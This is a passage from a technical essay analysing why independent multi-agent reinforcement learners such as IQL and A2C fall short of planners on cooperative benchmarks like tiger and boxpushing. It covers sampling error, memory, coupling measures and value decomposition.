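Teammates' exploration also does more harm in long episodes. If two agents each make a random move 10% of the time, neither makes one in 12% of 10-step episodes, 1.5% of 20-step episodes, and fewer than one in a billion 100-step episodes. Not every random move spoils a plan, but in a long episode an agent's partner almost never carries out the whole plan. This would help explain IQL's decline on boxpushing between horizons 10 and 100, though how much depends on how quickly exploration faded in those runs.

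A2C steadily scores 6 points per step on boxpushing, as we would expect if its agents push small boxes and leave the large one alone, but we can't confirm this from the score. The exact search by Sinha and colleagues also did badly on this task without the risk-seeking objective, so averaging over the partner's behaviour can lead to poor results even without exploration noise.

### Averages in IQL, samples in A2C

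IQL averages each action's value over everything the teammates did during training, including random moves and behaviour they have since dropped. Several remedies, such as the optimistic and lenient methods, change how much the bad outcomes count.

A2C averages over teammates too, because an action's advantage is its expected result against their current policies. In the climbing game with even odds, agent 1's advantages are −2.9 for $a$, −2.2 for $b$ and 5.1 for $c$, so the exact gradient also leads towards $c$. However, A2C learns only from recent plays, so old partner behaviour drops out faster. As the policies sharpen, the partner acts less randomly, and the small payoff increases from 5 to 6 to 7 become attractive.

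As an agent's policy becomes more deterministic, the agent also tries the alternatives less often and so learns less about them. The expected update for an action is proportional to how often the agent plays it. If agent 1 plays $b$ with probability 1%, about 37% of 100-round batches contain no $b$. If both agents play $a$ with probability 1%, they play $(a,a)$ once in 10,000 rounds on average. Each time one agent plays $a$ while the other plays $b$, the update further lowers the first agent's probability of playing $a$.

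Independent learners can move towards the wrong action by chance, even when the expected gradient points the right way. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, call the cause joint sampling error. In their example, two agents each choose $A$ or $B$ with even odds. Both get 12 if both choose $A$, and both get 2 if both choose $B$. If their choices differ, the agent that chose $A$ gets 0 and the other gets 6. The rewards are not shared, but the agents agree on which outcome is best. Action $A$ averages 6 and $B$ averages 4, so both agents should move towards $A$.

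Now suppose they play four times, and agent 1 chooses $A,B,A,B$ while agent 2 chooses $B,A,B,A$. Both get a reward of 0 every time they play $A$ and 6 every time they play $B$, so both move towards $B$. Each agent tried its two actions equally often, exactly as its policy prescribes. The sampling error is only in how often each pair of actions occurred, which neither agent can detect from its own data. In 32% of four-play batches, $(A,A)$ never occurs.

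Corrado and Hanna reduce this error by collecting the training data with a central policy, which raises the probability of action combinations that have come up too rarely. The agents still learn separate policies from the data. Over 100 runs per task, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on a small grid task, 19 on a task in which agents push a boulder together, and 10 on a foraging task. When each agent corrected only its own action frequencies, success on the grid task fell by 20 points. Two such agents can alternate between $(A,B)$ and $(B,A)$ forever, which keeps each agent's own data balanced although $(A,A)$ and $(B,B)$ never come up.

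The experiments do not measure A2C's losses on the planning benchmarks. Corrado and Hanna used MAPPO and IPPO, related policy-gradient methods that limit the size of each update. They also rescaled the rewards of some games so that the expected gradient favoured cooperation from the start. In the penalty game they set the penalty to 7, just below the limit of 8 above which $b$ has the better average. They note that in earlier work with the original rewards, such methods consistently reached the worse outcome. More accurate sampling would not prevent this.

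On the mars task, A2C matched the exact search in short episodes, so sampling error may not have hurt it there. Sampling error may still explain part of A2C's shortfall at horizon 100.

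## What does partial observability add to the problem?

In the climbing game, the only thing hidden from an agent is its partner's choice. In most of the planning benchmarks, the agents also cannot see the state, and each receives its own observations. Even an agent that knows its partner's policy exactly may then be unable to predict the partner's next action, because that action depends on what the partner has observed.

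The difficulty of the problem depends more on how information is divided among the agents than on how much of it is missing. If every agent sees the state, a planner can solve the problem in polynomial time. If no agent observes anything, the planner only has to find one fixed sequence of actions for each agent, which is NP-complete and so probably much easier than a NEXP-complete problem. If each agent sees a different part of the state, the problem is NEXP-complete, even when the combined observations would reveal the whole state.

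A single agent that cannot see the state can replace its history with a belief, a probability for each state, and update it after every observation. A team member cannot do this without assuming a policy for its partner, since the partner's actions also change the state and affect what both agents observe. Team members therefore end up with different beliefs. They must also take some actions mainly to gain information, and remember it until they can use it. The two-agent tiger problem has all of these difficulties and is small enough to work through by hand.

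### The rewards in the tiger problem

The team's reward depends on the two actions and on which door hides the tiger.

| Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| One listens, the other opens the treasure door | 9 |
| One listens, the other opens the tiger's door | −101 |
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| The agents open different doors | −100 |

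When both agents listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves and both agents hear a random side. An agent that was listening cannot tell this random sound from a real one, so it does not find out that its partner opened a door.

Peralez and colleagues give a formula for teams of any size that matches this table except in the last row, where it gives −90 for two agents that open different doors. The published two-agent scores fit −100, as a calculation below shows, so the difference affects at most the versions with three or more agents.

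### When should an agent open a door?

Suppose the partner listens and an agent believes with probability $b$ that it knows where the tiger is. Opening the other door is worth

$$9b-101(1-b)=110b-101,$$

and listening is worth −2, so opening is better only if $b$ is above 90%. One sound leaves $b$ below this threshold, at 0.85, while two sounds that agree raise it to

$$b=\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.97,$$

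where opening is worth the 5.7 points calculated earlier. Two sounds that disagree cancel out and put $b$ back at one half, where opening is worth −46.

Listening costs 2 points a step and earns nothing directly. It pays only if the agent acts on the sounds later. In a three-step episode, an agent can listen twice and then open a door if its two sounds agree, which happens 74.5% of the time. If its partner always listens, the team expects

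$$-4+0.745\times5.7-0.255\times2\approx-0.3,$$

whereas the team loses 6 points if both always listen. For agents that remember their sounds, always listening is therefore a person-by-person optimum only at horizons of one or two steps. At horizon 2 it is also the global optimum, worth −4.

As long as each agent acts only on the last sound it heard, opening a door at any one step scores 5.5 points less than listening. This kept the plain search by Sinha and colleagues at −2 per step.

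### Acting together without knowing what the partner heard

If the two agents could compare sounds after one round of listening, they would agree 74.5% of the time. They would then be 97% sure of the tiger's position and open the same door, for an expected reward of about 17.9. If the sounds disagreed, they would listen again. This team would expect about 10.8 points over two steps, while agents that cannot compare sounds can expect at most −4. If each of those agents opened the door its own single sound favoured, they would open different doors about a quarter of the time, and the second step would be worth about −12.2.

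The best policy for three steps is for each agent to listen twice and then open a door only if both sounds it heard came from the same side. An agent that has heard the tiger twice on the left does not know what its partner has heard, but it can calculate that the partner has heard the left side twice with probability 70%, one sound on each side with probability 25.5%, and the right side twice with probability 4.4%. Its expected reward is about 11.1 for opening the right-hand door and about 3.7 for listening, so the rule is a best response to a partner who also follows it.

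| Third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 52.2% | 20 | 10.44 |
| One opens the treasure door, one listens | 36.8% | 9 | 3.32 |
| Both listen | 6.5% | −2 | −0.13 |
| The agents open different doors | 3.3% | −100 | −3.25 |
| One opens the tiger's door, one listens | 1.1% | −101 | −1.16 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.05% | −50 | −0.03 |

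The contributions add up to 9.19, and the two listening steps subtract 4, so the policy's expected return is 5.19. Opening different doors lowers that return more than any other failure, though it happens only once in about thirty attempts. The same table shows which reward the benchmark uses for this failure. Two rounds of the policy have an expected return of 10.38, which matches the best planners' score at horizon 6 reported by Sinha and colleagues. With a reward of −90 for different doors, the two rounds would return 11.03.

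Opening a door makes the old sounds useless, so in longer episodes the agents can repeat the round. Three rounds score 15.57 at horizon 9. A tenth step lowers the planner's score to 15.18, because the agents still have to act in it. The best option seems to be to listen a third time in one of the rounds, after which each agent opens a door only if all three of its sounds agree. This four-step round scores 4.80. Thirty-two three-step rounds and one four-step round take 100 steps and score 170.91, the same as the planner at that horizon. So a policy that never uses more than the last three sounds can match the planner.

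The agents do have to stay synchronized. If one of them opens a door a step early, the tiger moves, and the other agent keeps relying on sounds that no longer indicate where the tiger is. After two agreeing sounds, it still estimates that opening a door while its partner listens is worth 5.7, when it is actually worth −46.

Exploration causes the same problem to a lesser degree. If a partner that intends to listen makes a random move 10% of the time, spread evenly over its three actions, it opens a door on one step in fifteen. After two agreeing sounds, the agent is right about where the tiger is 94% of the time instead of 97%, and the advantage of opening a door over listening falls from 7.7 points to 4.6.

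The problem is much worse early in training, when a partner still acts at random and listens on only one step in three, so most sounds are noise. With such a partner, listening is worth −31.3 on average and opening a door blindly −53.7, so both agents first learn to stop opening doors. This makes the sounds informative, but by then neither agent is trying to open the doors that the sounds could help it choose between.

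### How much memory the benchmarks need

Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of memory states in their full method. An agent with one memory state has no memory, so it acts only on its latest observation and the time step.

| Task and horizon | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger, 20 | −31.77 | 27.63 | 31.58 | 30.69 |
| tiger, 50 | −80.90 | 54.11 | 71.64 | 69.71 |
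| tiger, 100 | −123.01 | 120.30 | 145.14 | 152.04 |
| boxpushing, 100 | 2228.57 | 2352.18 | 2410.70 | 2421.33 |
| mars, 100 | 252.63 | 251.95 | 253.93 | – |

On tiger at horizon 100, one extra memory state is worth 243 points. On boxpushing, agents without memory already reach 92% of the best known value, and four states bring them to 99.5%. On mars, memory makes a difference of less than 1% at this horizon. (Sinha and colleagues give the score 252.63 for two memory states in their main comparison and for one in this experiment, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

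The tiger scores are lower bounds on the best score possible with each amount of memory. With two memory states, an agent can store the first sound of a round and compare it with the second. Because the policies can depend on the time step, the agents can also stay synchronized. Two memory states therefore allow thirty-three short rounds and one final listening step, worth 169.30, but the search found only 120.30. At horizons 20 and 50, the search did slightly worse with four states than with three, although agents with four states can carry out any three-state policy. Part of the gain from extra memory at horizon 100 probably comes from giving the search more ways out of poor local optima. At horizon 20, the three-state agents scored higher than the planner of Peralez and colleagues, 31.58 to 30.37.

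Agents without memory can score better than −200 by using the clock, even though opening a door after a single sound looks like a losing bet. Both agents listen on every other step, and on the steps between they alternate between two rules. Under the first, an agent opens the left door only if it has just heard the tiger on the right. Under the second, it opens the right door only if it has just heard the tiger on the left. If nobody opens a door under the first rule, the tiger is probably on the left, so the right door is probably safe when the second rule applies. In the long run, the door that the current rule allows agents to open is safe 63% of the time. This schedule scores about −108 over 100 steps, 15 points better than the memoryless policy that the search found. If only one agent follows it while its partner always listens, the gain is less than 2 points, so a team without memory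 has almost no way to leave the always-listen policy by changing one agent at a time.

Boxpushing is a much larger problem than tiger, with 100 states instead of two, but an agent can see most of what it needs to know. Its current view and the clock are enough to choose a good action at each step. Each agent observes what is directly in front of it. Under the memoryless policy, when every move succeeds, both agents first see an empty cell and move forward. They then see each other and turn towards the large box, and at the third step they see the box and push it, which resets the task. If one agent's first move fails, it turns and pushes its small box instead, which brings a small reward and also resets the task.

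On mars, a rover observes its own position and whether anyone has already carried out an experiment at that site, so it doesn't have to remember this. Amato notes that memoryless policies do well only in limited cases, such as when the history does not help with the decision. Boxpushing and mars come close to this, but tiger does not. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the amount of memory a task requires should count towards its difficulty, along with the number of states, actions and observations.

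On tiger at horizon 100, the memoryless search scored −123.01, while A2C scored −184.71 and IQL scored −165.42, so even on this task missing memory does not fully explain the learners' low scores.

### What recurrent networks add for A2C and IQL

A table with an entry for every local history grows quickly. In the tiger problem, an agent can have had 36 different histories of actions and observations by its third decision and 7,776 by its sixth. Over ten steps there are about 12 million, and at horizon 100 a table is infeasible. Because each history has its own entry, what the agent learns from the first round of listening doesn't carry over to the second. It has to learn the same rule again for each new history, with fewer visits to each.

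The usual alternative is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next. With $z_t$ for this hidden state,

$$z_t=f(z_{t-1},a_{i,t-1},o_{i,t}),$$

where training adjusts the function $f$ along with the rest of the network. In IQL the Q-values depend on $z_t$ instead of the full history, and in A2C the policy and the critic do. The hidden state has the same role as the memory states of Sinha and colleagues, except that it is a vector and the learner has to find out by trial and error what to put in it. If it learns to forget the old sounds when a round ends, one rule can serve for every round. A recurrent network does not give the agent any information about its partner. The hidden state summarizes only what the agent itself did and observed.

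The network has the same difficulty as the plain search, because storing the first sound and acting on it pay off only together. Consider an agent at the third step of a round, beside a partner that listens, whose hidden state does not yet separate agreeing sounds from disagreeing ones. If it opens the door that its latest sound favours, the result is worth

$$0.745\times5.7-0.255\times46\approx-7.5,$$

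an average over a good bet and a terrible one. From this average the agent learns to open doors less often at every history, including those where it should open one. Once it rarely opens a door, it sees few examples from which the network could learn to tell the two cases apart. The same kind of averaging leads agents astray in the climbing game, but there they average over the partner's actions, and here over their own forgotten past.

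It is unclear how much of this applies to the runs on the planning benchmarks, because Peralez and colleagues do not say whether A2C and IQL used recurrent networks, a window of recent observations or only the latest one. On the tiger problem at horizon 10, both learners scored above −2, while the memoryless schedule with alternating rules scores about −14.6, so the learners probably remembered at least one earlier sound. By horizon 100, both had fallen below what a memoryless team can achieve. If they had memory, they used it poorly in long episodes. Erasing the trained agents' hidden state at every step and measuring the drop in score would show how much they relied on it.

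Experiments suggest that agents with recurrent networks often do not use them as intended. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports a case study in which agents that learned together settled on conventions, fixed patterns of joint behaviour that did not depend on their observations or recurrent state. The same networks learned policies that did depend on the state once the task stopped rewarding such conventions, so the paper attributes the problem more to the design of the environments than to the networks. Abel and Storkey (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, similarly found that memoryless policies matched agents with memory in over half of the scenarios they tested.

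Tiger has no good convention of this kind, because agents that ignore the sounds cannot do better than always listening. The case study makes it plausible that a recurrent learner has the capacity to solve tiger, since the task requires very little memory. But the agents in the case study switched to observing the state when conventions stopped yielding good rewards, whereas in tiger an agent that starts using its observations before it has learned to use its memory does worse than one that ignores them.

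## Does weak coupling predict where independent learners succeed?

Peralez and colleagues attribute the learners' good scores to weak coupling but do not define the term. Witwicki and Durfee (2011), in *Towards a Unifying Characterization for Quantifying Weak Coupling in Dec-POMDPs*, point out that researchers who call a problem "weakly-coupled" or "loosely-coupled" have slightly different restrictions in mind. In gridsmall, for example, the agents are weakly coupled in the sense that neither can block or move the other, but strongly coupled in the sense that neither earns anything unless both are in the same cell.

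### Independent transitions, observations and rewards

Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, distinguish three kinds of independence. They consider tasks whose state consists of a part $s_i$ for each agent and a part $s_0$ that concerns all of them, such as the time of day.

- A task has independent transitions if the next value of $s_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own part, the shared part and agent $i$'s own action, and if no agent's action changes the shared part.
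- It has independent observations if what agent $i$ observes depends only on its own action, its own part and the shared part.
- It has independent rewards if each agent has a reward $R_i(s_i,s_0,a_i)$ of its own, and the team reward rises exactly when one of these rises. The usual example is a sum, $R=R_1+\dots+R_n$.

A task with all three properties is $n$ separate single-agent tasks, so independent learners lose nothing by ignoring one another. If each learner receives only the summed reward, its teammates' contributions add noise but do not change which action is best.

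When only some of the properties hold, the worst-case difficulty depends on which ones. The general problem stays NEXP-complete when the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state, but a task with a joint reward is only NP-complete if its transitions and observations are also independent. Each agent then sees its own part of the state exactly and learns nothing about its teammates from it, so it needs only its current local state and the time step to choose an action. Its policy is therefore a short table, and an algorithm can check a proposed joint policy quickly.

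Allen and Zilberstein prove that planning is still NEXP-complete for tasks with independent rewards if transitions or observations depend on teammates. One agent's action can determine another agent's state, and so which rewards that agent can still earn. This dependence is enough to rebuild the tiling puzzle from the original hardness proof.

Tasks in which the agents interact only through certain events, such as one agent finishing a job that another has to wait for, are also NEXP-complete if the number of such dependencies grows in proportion to the number of states. The complexity drops to NP only if the number of dependencies grows logarithmically with the number of states.

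These are again worst-case results for exact algorithms, and they do not show how good a joint policy a learner reaches. NP-complete problems can have many poor local optima. Allen, Petrik and Zilberstein note in *Interaction Structure and Dimensionality Reduction in Decentralized MDPs* that researchers know less about how hard particular instances are than about the worst case.

### Three dimensions of coupling

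Witwicki and Durfee treat coupling as a matter of degree and measure it along three dimensions.

Agent scope is the number of agents whose policies affect one agent's share of the team value. In the first example, agent 1 has to finish certain jobs before agents 2 and 3 can start theirs. Once agent 1's policy is fixed, agents 2 and 3 can plan without considering each other. If each agent has 100 policies, trying every combination takes a million evaluations, while planning for agents 2 and 3 separately takes 20,100.

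State factor scope is the part of the state that an agent must track to compute a best response. In a task with independent transitions and local observability, this can be little more than the agent's own part.

Degree of influence is the fraction of an agent's policies that differ in their effect on others. Two policies are equivalent if every teammate's best response to them is the same. For example, if agent 1 affects agent 2 only through when it finishes one job, all of its policies that finish that job at the same time are equivalent.

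The three dimensions enter one bound on the time that a planner needs to find the optimum:

$$O\big(n\cdot \mathrm{EXP}(X)\cdot (d\,|\Pi|)^{\omega}+n\,C\big).$$

$n$ is the number of parts into which the team value splits, $X$ the size of the largest state factor scope, $|\Pi|$ the largest number of policies that any agent has, $d$ the degree of influence, and $C$ the cost of sorting policies into classes. The exponent $\omega$, the induced width, reflects the agent scope. It is 1 when one agent enables three others, and 3 when three agents all enable the same one. If each agent has 100 policies that all differ in effect, the power with exponent $\omega$ is 100 in the first arrangement and a million in the second. If only five of each agent's policies differ in effect, the values are 5 and 125.

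Witwicki and Durfee tested this on random four-agent problems with both arrangements. They varied the time window in which each job had to be done, because narrow windows leave an agent few ways to influence its teammates. The arrangement of the agents hardly affected their planner's running time when the windows were narrow. It made a large difference when the windows were wide, as the bound predicted.

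The framework also explains two results that a simpler notion of coupling would not. A version of JESP, the planner that alternates best responses, was intractable on some problems with only two agents, probably because each agent had to track the other's state variables. Another planner found optimal solutions for four agents whose actions affected one another's transitions, because the agents had few distinct ways to influence one another.

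The framework does not distinguish the seven benchmarks well. In a two-agent task with a joint reward, each agent's policy affects the value of the other's, so the exponent is 1 for every task. The second and third dimensions do vary, but they determine how long an exact search takes, which does not explain why a learner stops at a poor joint policy.

### How much one agent influences the outcome

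Another measure needs no special structure. It goes back to Allen and Zilberstein (2007), in *Agent Influence as a Predictor of Difficulty for Decentralized Problem-Solving*, and Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments*, develops it in detail. Allen asks how much an agent's action reveals about what happens next, and answers with mutual information, a standard measure of how far knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For rewards, the influence of agent $i$ is

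$$I(R;A_i)=\sum_{r,a_i}p(r,a_i)\log\frac{p(r,a_i)}{p(r)\,p(a_i)},$$

where the states and all agents' actions are drawn uniformly at random. Allen defines influence on the next state and on the joint observation in the same way, and adds the three.

All three are necessary. In one of Allen's examples, an agent decides whether to switch on the light before a coin is flipped, and its partner then guesses how the coin landed. The first agent affects neither the coin nor the payment, but the team expects 10 dollars with the light on and 5 with it off.

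The influence gap of a two-agent problem is the difference between the agents' influences. Allen generated 900 small problems, excluded those that were effectively single-agent, and ran an exact planning algorithm on the remaining 755. He called a problem hard if the algorithm could plan only three or four steps ahead before running out of memory, and easy if it reached 100 steps. Of the problems with a gap of zero, 69% were hard and 15% easy. Of those with a large gap, 4% were hard and 70% easy. So problems tended to be easier when one agent had much more influence than the other.

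Problems with independent transitions were hard more often than others, although Allen had expected them to be easier because their worst case is better. Half of them had a gap of zero, compared with 18% of the problems with ordinary transitions, which is consistent with the gap being the better predictor of difficulty.

But the gap measures how unequal the agents are, not how strongly they are coupled. In tiger, recycling, boxpushing and the two meeting tasks, the agents have interchangeable or mirror-image roles, so the gap is zero. A2C's results on those five tasks range from a negative score to 99.9% of the planner's, so the gap cannot explain the differences between them.

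Even a single agent's influence can be a misleading measure of coupling. In a one-step game, two agents each choose one of two actions, and the reward is 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. When an agent's partner chooses at random, both of the agent's actions give an average reward of 0.5. Each agent's measured influence is therefore zero, even though the reward depends entirely on whether the choices match. Independent learners face the same averages at the start of training, when their partners still act at random.

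### Bounds on the distance from the optimum

A direct link between coupling and local optima would be a theorem that limits how far below the optimum independent learners can finish, given how strongly the agents depend on one another. For a one-step game it takes only a few lines. Suppose that the team reward $R(a_1,a_2)$ never differs by more than $\mathcal E_r$ from a sum $f(a_1)+g(a_2)$. Let $(a_1,a_2)$ be a person-by-person optimum and $(o_1,o_2)$ the global one. Agent 1 gains nothing by switching to $o_1$ alone, so

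$$f(o_1)+g(a_2)-\mathcal E_r\le R(o_1,a_2)\le R(a_1,a_2)\le f(a_1)+g(a_2)+\mathcal E_r,$$

which means that $f(o_1)$ exceeds $f(a_1)$ by at most $2\mathcal E_r$. The same holds for $g$. The team therefore loses at most $6\mathcal E_r$ by stopping at the inferior pair. If the reward splits exactly, it loses nothing, because no inferior person-by-person optimum exists.

Weak coupling keeps the loss small, but strong coupling does not necessarily cause a loss. In the matching game, the best sum is the constant ½, so $\mathcal E_r=0.5$. Both matching pairs give a reward of 1, so neither is a poor local optimum. Lowering the reward for one of them to 0.5 reduces the best value of $\mathcal E_r$ to 0.375, so the game is less strongly coupled by this measure, but that pair is now a poor local optimum. Witwicki and Durfee's degree of influence is the same in both games, because each action has a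 different best response.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a bound of this kind for tasks with many steps. They compare the task with the nearest separable one, in which every agent's part of the state evolves on its own. The dependence level $\mathcal E$ is the distance between the two:

$$\mathcal E=\min_{\hat P\ \text{separable}}\ \max_{s,a}\ \big\|P_a(s,\cdot)-\hat P_a(s,\cdot)\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

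The total variation distance on the right is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event, so $\mathcal E$ is 0 for independent transitions and at most 1.

The proof has three steps. First, each agent's Q-table converges to the solution of an averaged problem, in which the agent's own state stands in for the whole state. Second, that solution differs from the agent's true values in the separable task by an amount proportional to $\mathcal E$. Third, the optimal values of the separable task and the real one also differ by an amount proportional to $\mathcal E$. After $K$ learning steps, the value of the learned joint policy falls short of the global optimum by at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, up to logarithms, plus

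$$\frac{8\,n\,\gamma\,\mathcal E}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

which does not shrink however long the agents train. For an independent actor-critic method, the corresponding term has $(1-\gamma)^4$ in the denominator. This method uses natural gradients, which rescale each policy update, so it is not the A2C of the benchmarks.

The bound is very loose at the levels of dependence found in practice. Jin and colleagues scale each agent's reward to lie between 0 and 1, so no team can earn more than $n/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\mathcal E$ is below $(1-\gamma)^2/(8\gamma)$, which is about 0.0014 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.000013 for $\gamma=0.99$. Their own experiment used three agents with two states and two actions each, and merged two of the agents into one. The three possible pairings left far higher dependence levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Over 100 runs, both algorithms did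 best with the pairing that gave 0.5. This is consistent with the theory that weaker dependence gives better results, but three pairings of one artificial task are weak evidence.

The assumptions also differ from the benchmarks in ways that matter for local optima. Each agent sees its own part of the state and learns from its own reward, whereas all seven benchmarks have a joint reward. Jin and colleagues note that a joint reward would add its own dependence level to the bound, defined like the $\mathcal E_r$ above with $f$ and $g$ depending on each agent's state and action. In their version of IQL, the agents also gather data with fixed policies, so no agent's environment changes during training.

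With $\mathcal E$ fixed, the bound on the loss, as a fraction of the most a team could earn, grows roughly with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which acts as the length of the episode. Longer episodes can therefore leave more room for loss even when a task's coupling stays the same, which fits IQL's decline on boxpushing as the horizon grew. However, A2C's share on boxpushing hardly changed, and the bound only limits how large the loss can be, so it doesn't predict the actual loss.

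More recent work refines how coupling is defined instead of tightening this bound. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error of Q-learning by separate groups of agents at $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest one-step loss from the groups choosing their actions separately. The new bound grows more slowly with episode length, but it assumes that the team value is a sum over groups. In a two-agent task with a joint reward, this may hold only if both agents are in the same group.

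*Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025) studies agents that affect each other only when they are close, and proves that groups far enough apart stay independent for a certain number of steps. Gridsmall has no such period of independence, because any two agents on its four cells can meet after one move.

Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, draw separate graphs of who affects whose state, who observes whom and who affects whose reward. From these they derive the set of agents whose information is needed to compute one agent's value exactly. Their example is a building in which each room has its own thermostat and target temperature. Only heat passing through the walls couples the rooms, but with enough steps left, a room's value depends on its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. In a task where every agent's reward depends on the whole team,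 the set contains every agent from the start. By this exact criterion, all seven benchmarks are fully coupled.

### Classifying the benchmarks

The table compares each task's structure with the learners' score as a fraction of the planner's, at horizon 100 for two agents and at horizon 10 for larger teams. All the tasks have joint rewards, so only transitions and observations can be independent.

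| Task | How the agents affect each other | Independent transitions and observations | A2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recycling, 2 robots | reward for a big can | yes | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| grid3x3 | reward for meeting | yes | 98% | over 99.9% |
| gridsmall, 2 agents | reward for meeting | yes | 73% | 61% |
| mabc | collisions on the channel | no | 99% | 99% |
| mars | shared sites, joint drilling | no | 60% | 49% |
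| boxpushing | moving boxes, resetting the task | no | 25% | 24% |
| tiger | resetting the tiger, spoiling sounds | no | negative | negative |
| recycling, 3 to 7 robots | reward for a big can | yes | 46–56% | 49–56% |
| gridsmall, 3 agents | reward for meeting | yes | 6% | 10% |
| gridsmall, 4 agents | reward for meeting | yes | 37% | 45% |

Peralez and colleagues call the recycling and grid3x3 tasks weakly coupled. Both tasks have independent transitions and observations, and each agent sees its own part of the state, which is its battery level in recycling and its cell in grid3x3. Both therefore belong to the NP-complete class. This may be close to what Peralez and colleagues meant by weak coupling.

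Gridsmall doesn't fit this pattern. The learners did far worse on it than on grid3x3, although both measures are the same for the two tasks. The agents' movements and observations are as independent in gridsmall as in grid3x3, and $\mathcal E$ is 0 in both. Both tasks also give a reward of 1 for a meeting, so the best sum is again the constant ½ and $\mathcal E_r$ is 0.5.

Mabc is the opposite kind of counterexample, because its coupling is stronger than gridsmall's but the learners reached 99%. In the usual version of the task, both agents start with a packet to send. One agent's buffer refills with probability 0.9 per step and the other's with probability 0.1. If the slow agent sends alone, its buffer is full at the next step with probability 0.1. If both send, the packets collide and its buffer stays full. No separable model can match both cases, so $\mathcal E$ is at least 0.45, and $\mathcal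 E_r$ is 0.5, as in the meeting tasks.

If the fast agent sends at every step and the slow one never does, the team earns 1 point at the first step and 0.9 at each later one, or $0.9H+0.1$ over $H$ steps. If the slow agent sends once at the start while the fast one waits, the total rises to $0.9H+0.2$. IQL's scores at the four horizons are 9.20, 18.20, 36.20 and 90.20, which all equal $0.9H+0.2$, and A2C's scores match one formula or the other. The planner earns 90.76 over 100 steps, so agents that coordinate their turns gain about half a point over agents that hardly interact.

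### Observability and the number of agents

The prediction that learners succeed whenever transitions and observations are independent holds for five of the seven two-agent tasks and fails for gridsmall and mabc. In gridsmall, an agent sees its column but not its row. If the prediction also requires each agent to see all of its own part of the state, it fails only for mabc.

The missing row plausibly matters a great deal. In grid3x3, the planner's agents earn a point at every late step, because they know when they have reached the meeting point and can stay there. In gridsmall, the best planning result gains about 51 points over the 60 steps between horizons 40 and 100. Over the same steps, A2C gains 34 points and IQL gains 24, while agents placed at random would gain 15. So even a planner loses some reward when the row is hidden, and the learners lose much more. The comparison between the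 grids is confounded, because moves in gridsmall go wrong half the time and agents can meet in any of four cells. Running the learners on a version of gridsmall that reveals the row would show how much of their loss comes from not seeing it.

Observability does not explain the rest. On mars and boxpushing, policies without memory score far above the learners, so the agents can observe most of what they need. Observability also does not explain the results for the larger recycling teams, since each robot still observes its own battery level and has independent transitions.

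The number of agents that must act together seems the natural explanation here, since a big can requires the whole team, but it cannot be the full explanation either unless the three-agent runs were unlucky. In gridsmall, $\mathcal E_r$ stays at exactly 0.5 however many agents have to meet, while a chance meeting becomes four times rarer with each agent added. The learners' share falls sharply from two agents to three, as this would suggest, but rises again with the fourth.

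At horizon 10 in the recycling task, the learners do about as well per robot with three robots as with two. A2C earns 1.57 points per robot per step with two robots and 1.53 with three, and IQL earns 1.57 and 1.58, while the planner's figure rises by more than three quarters. The learners' share of the planner's score therefore falls mainly because the best plan becomes much more valuable.

If small cans give the same reward in both versions, the learners' near-perfect score with two robots is weak evidence that they can coordinate, because a pair that hardly coordinates may already be close to the optimum, as on mabc. Grid3x3 is the exception among the successes, since its agents earn nothing without meeting. But agents that fail to meet there get no penalty beyond the missed point, and no other plan gives a small, steady reward that could draw them away from meeting.

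Boxpushing does offer such a plan, in the small boxes that an agent can push alone.

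## Do value decomposition and centralized critics avoid the local optima?

An agent that learns alone learns to prefer the small boxes because it averages each action's value over its partner's actions. A training algorithm that records both agents' actions could value each combination separately and learn that the large box gives a higher reward when both push. Value decomposition uses this information to learn Q-values, and centralized critics use it to estimate policy gradients.

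### A team value that is a sum

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced value-decomposition networks (VDN). VDN approximates the value of a joint action as a sum with one term per agent:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

During training, the algorithm compares this sum with a target based on the team reward,

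$$y=r+\gamma\sum_i\max_{b}Q_i(h_i',b),$$

and adjusts all the agents' networks together to shrink the difference. After training, each agent picks the action with its highest $Q_i$. A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so these separate choices also maximize $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

Summing the agents' values reduces one kind of misplaced credit in independent learning. Suppose robot 1 idles while robot 2 earns a point for a small can. IQL raises robot 1's value for idling. Under VDN, once $Q_2$ accounts for the point, the sum already matches the target and $Q_1$ doesn't change. Sunehag and colleagues also wanted to avoid the "lazy agent" problem, which they saw when a single learner controlled both agents. One agent learned something useful, and the other then learned to do nothing because its exploration interfered with the first agent. In their two-player maze games, VDN did better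 than both the single controller and independent learners.

Sunehag and colleagues also write that VDN eases the coordination problem that Claus and Boutilier described. A one-step game suggests otherwise. Two agents each choose $a$, $b$ or $c$. The team gets 8 if both choose $a$, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose the training data contain all nine action pairs equally often.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived a formula for the best-fitting sum when the agents collect the data by choosing their actions independently. For a one-step game with two agents it is

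$$Q_i(a_i)=\bar R_i(a_i)-\tfrac12\bar R,$$

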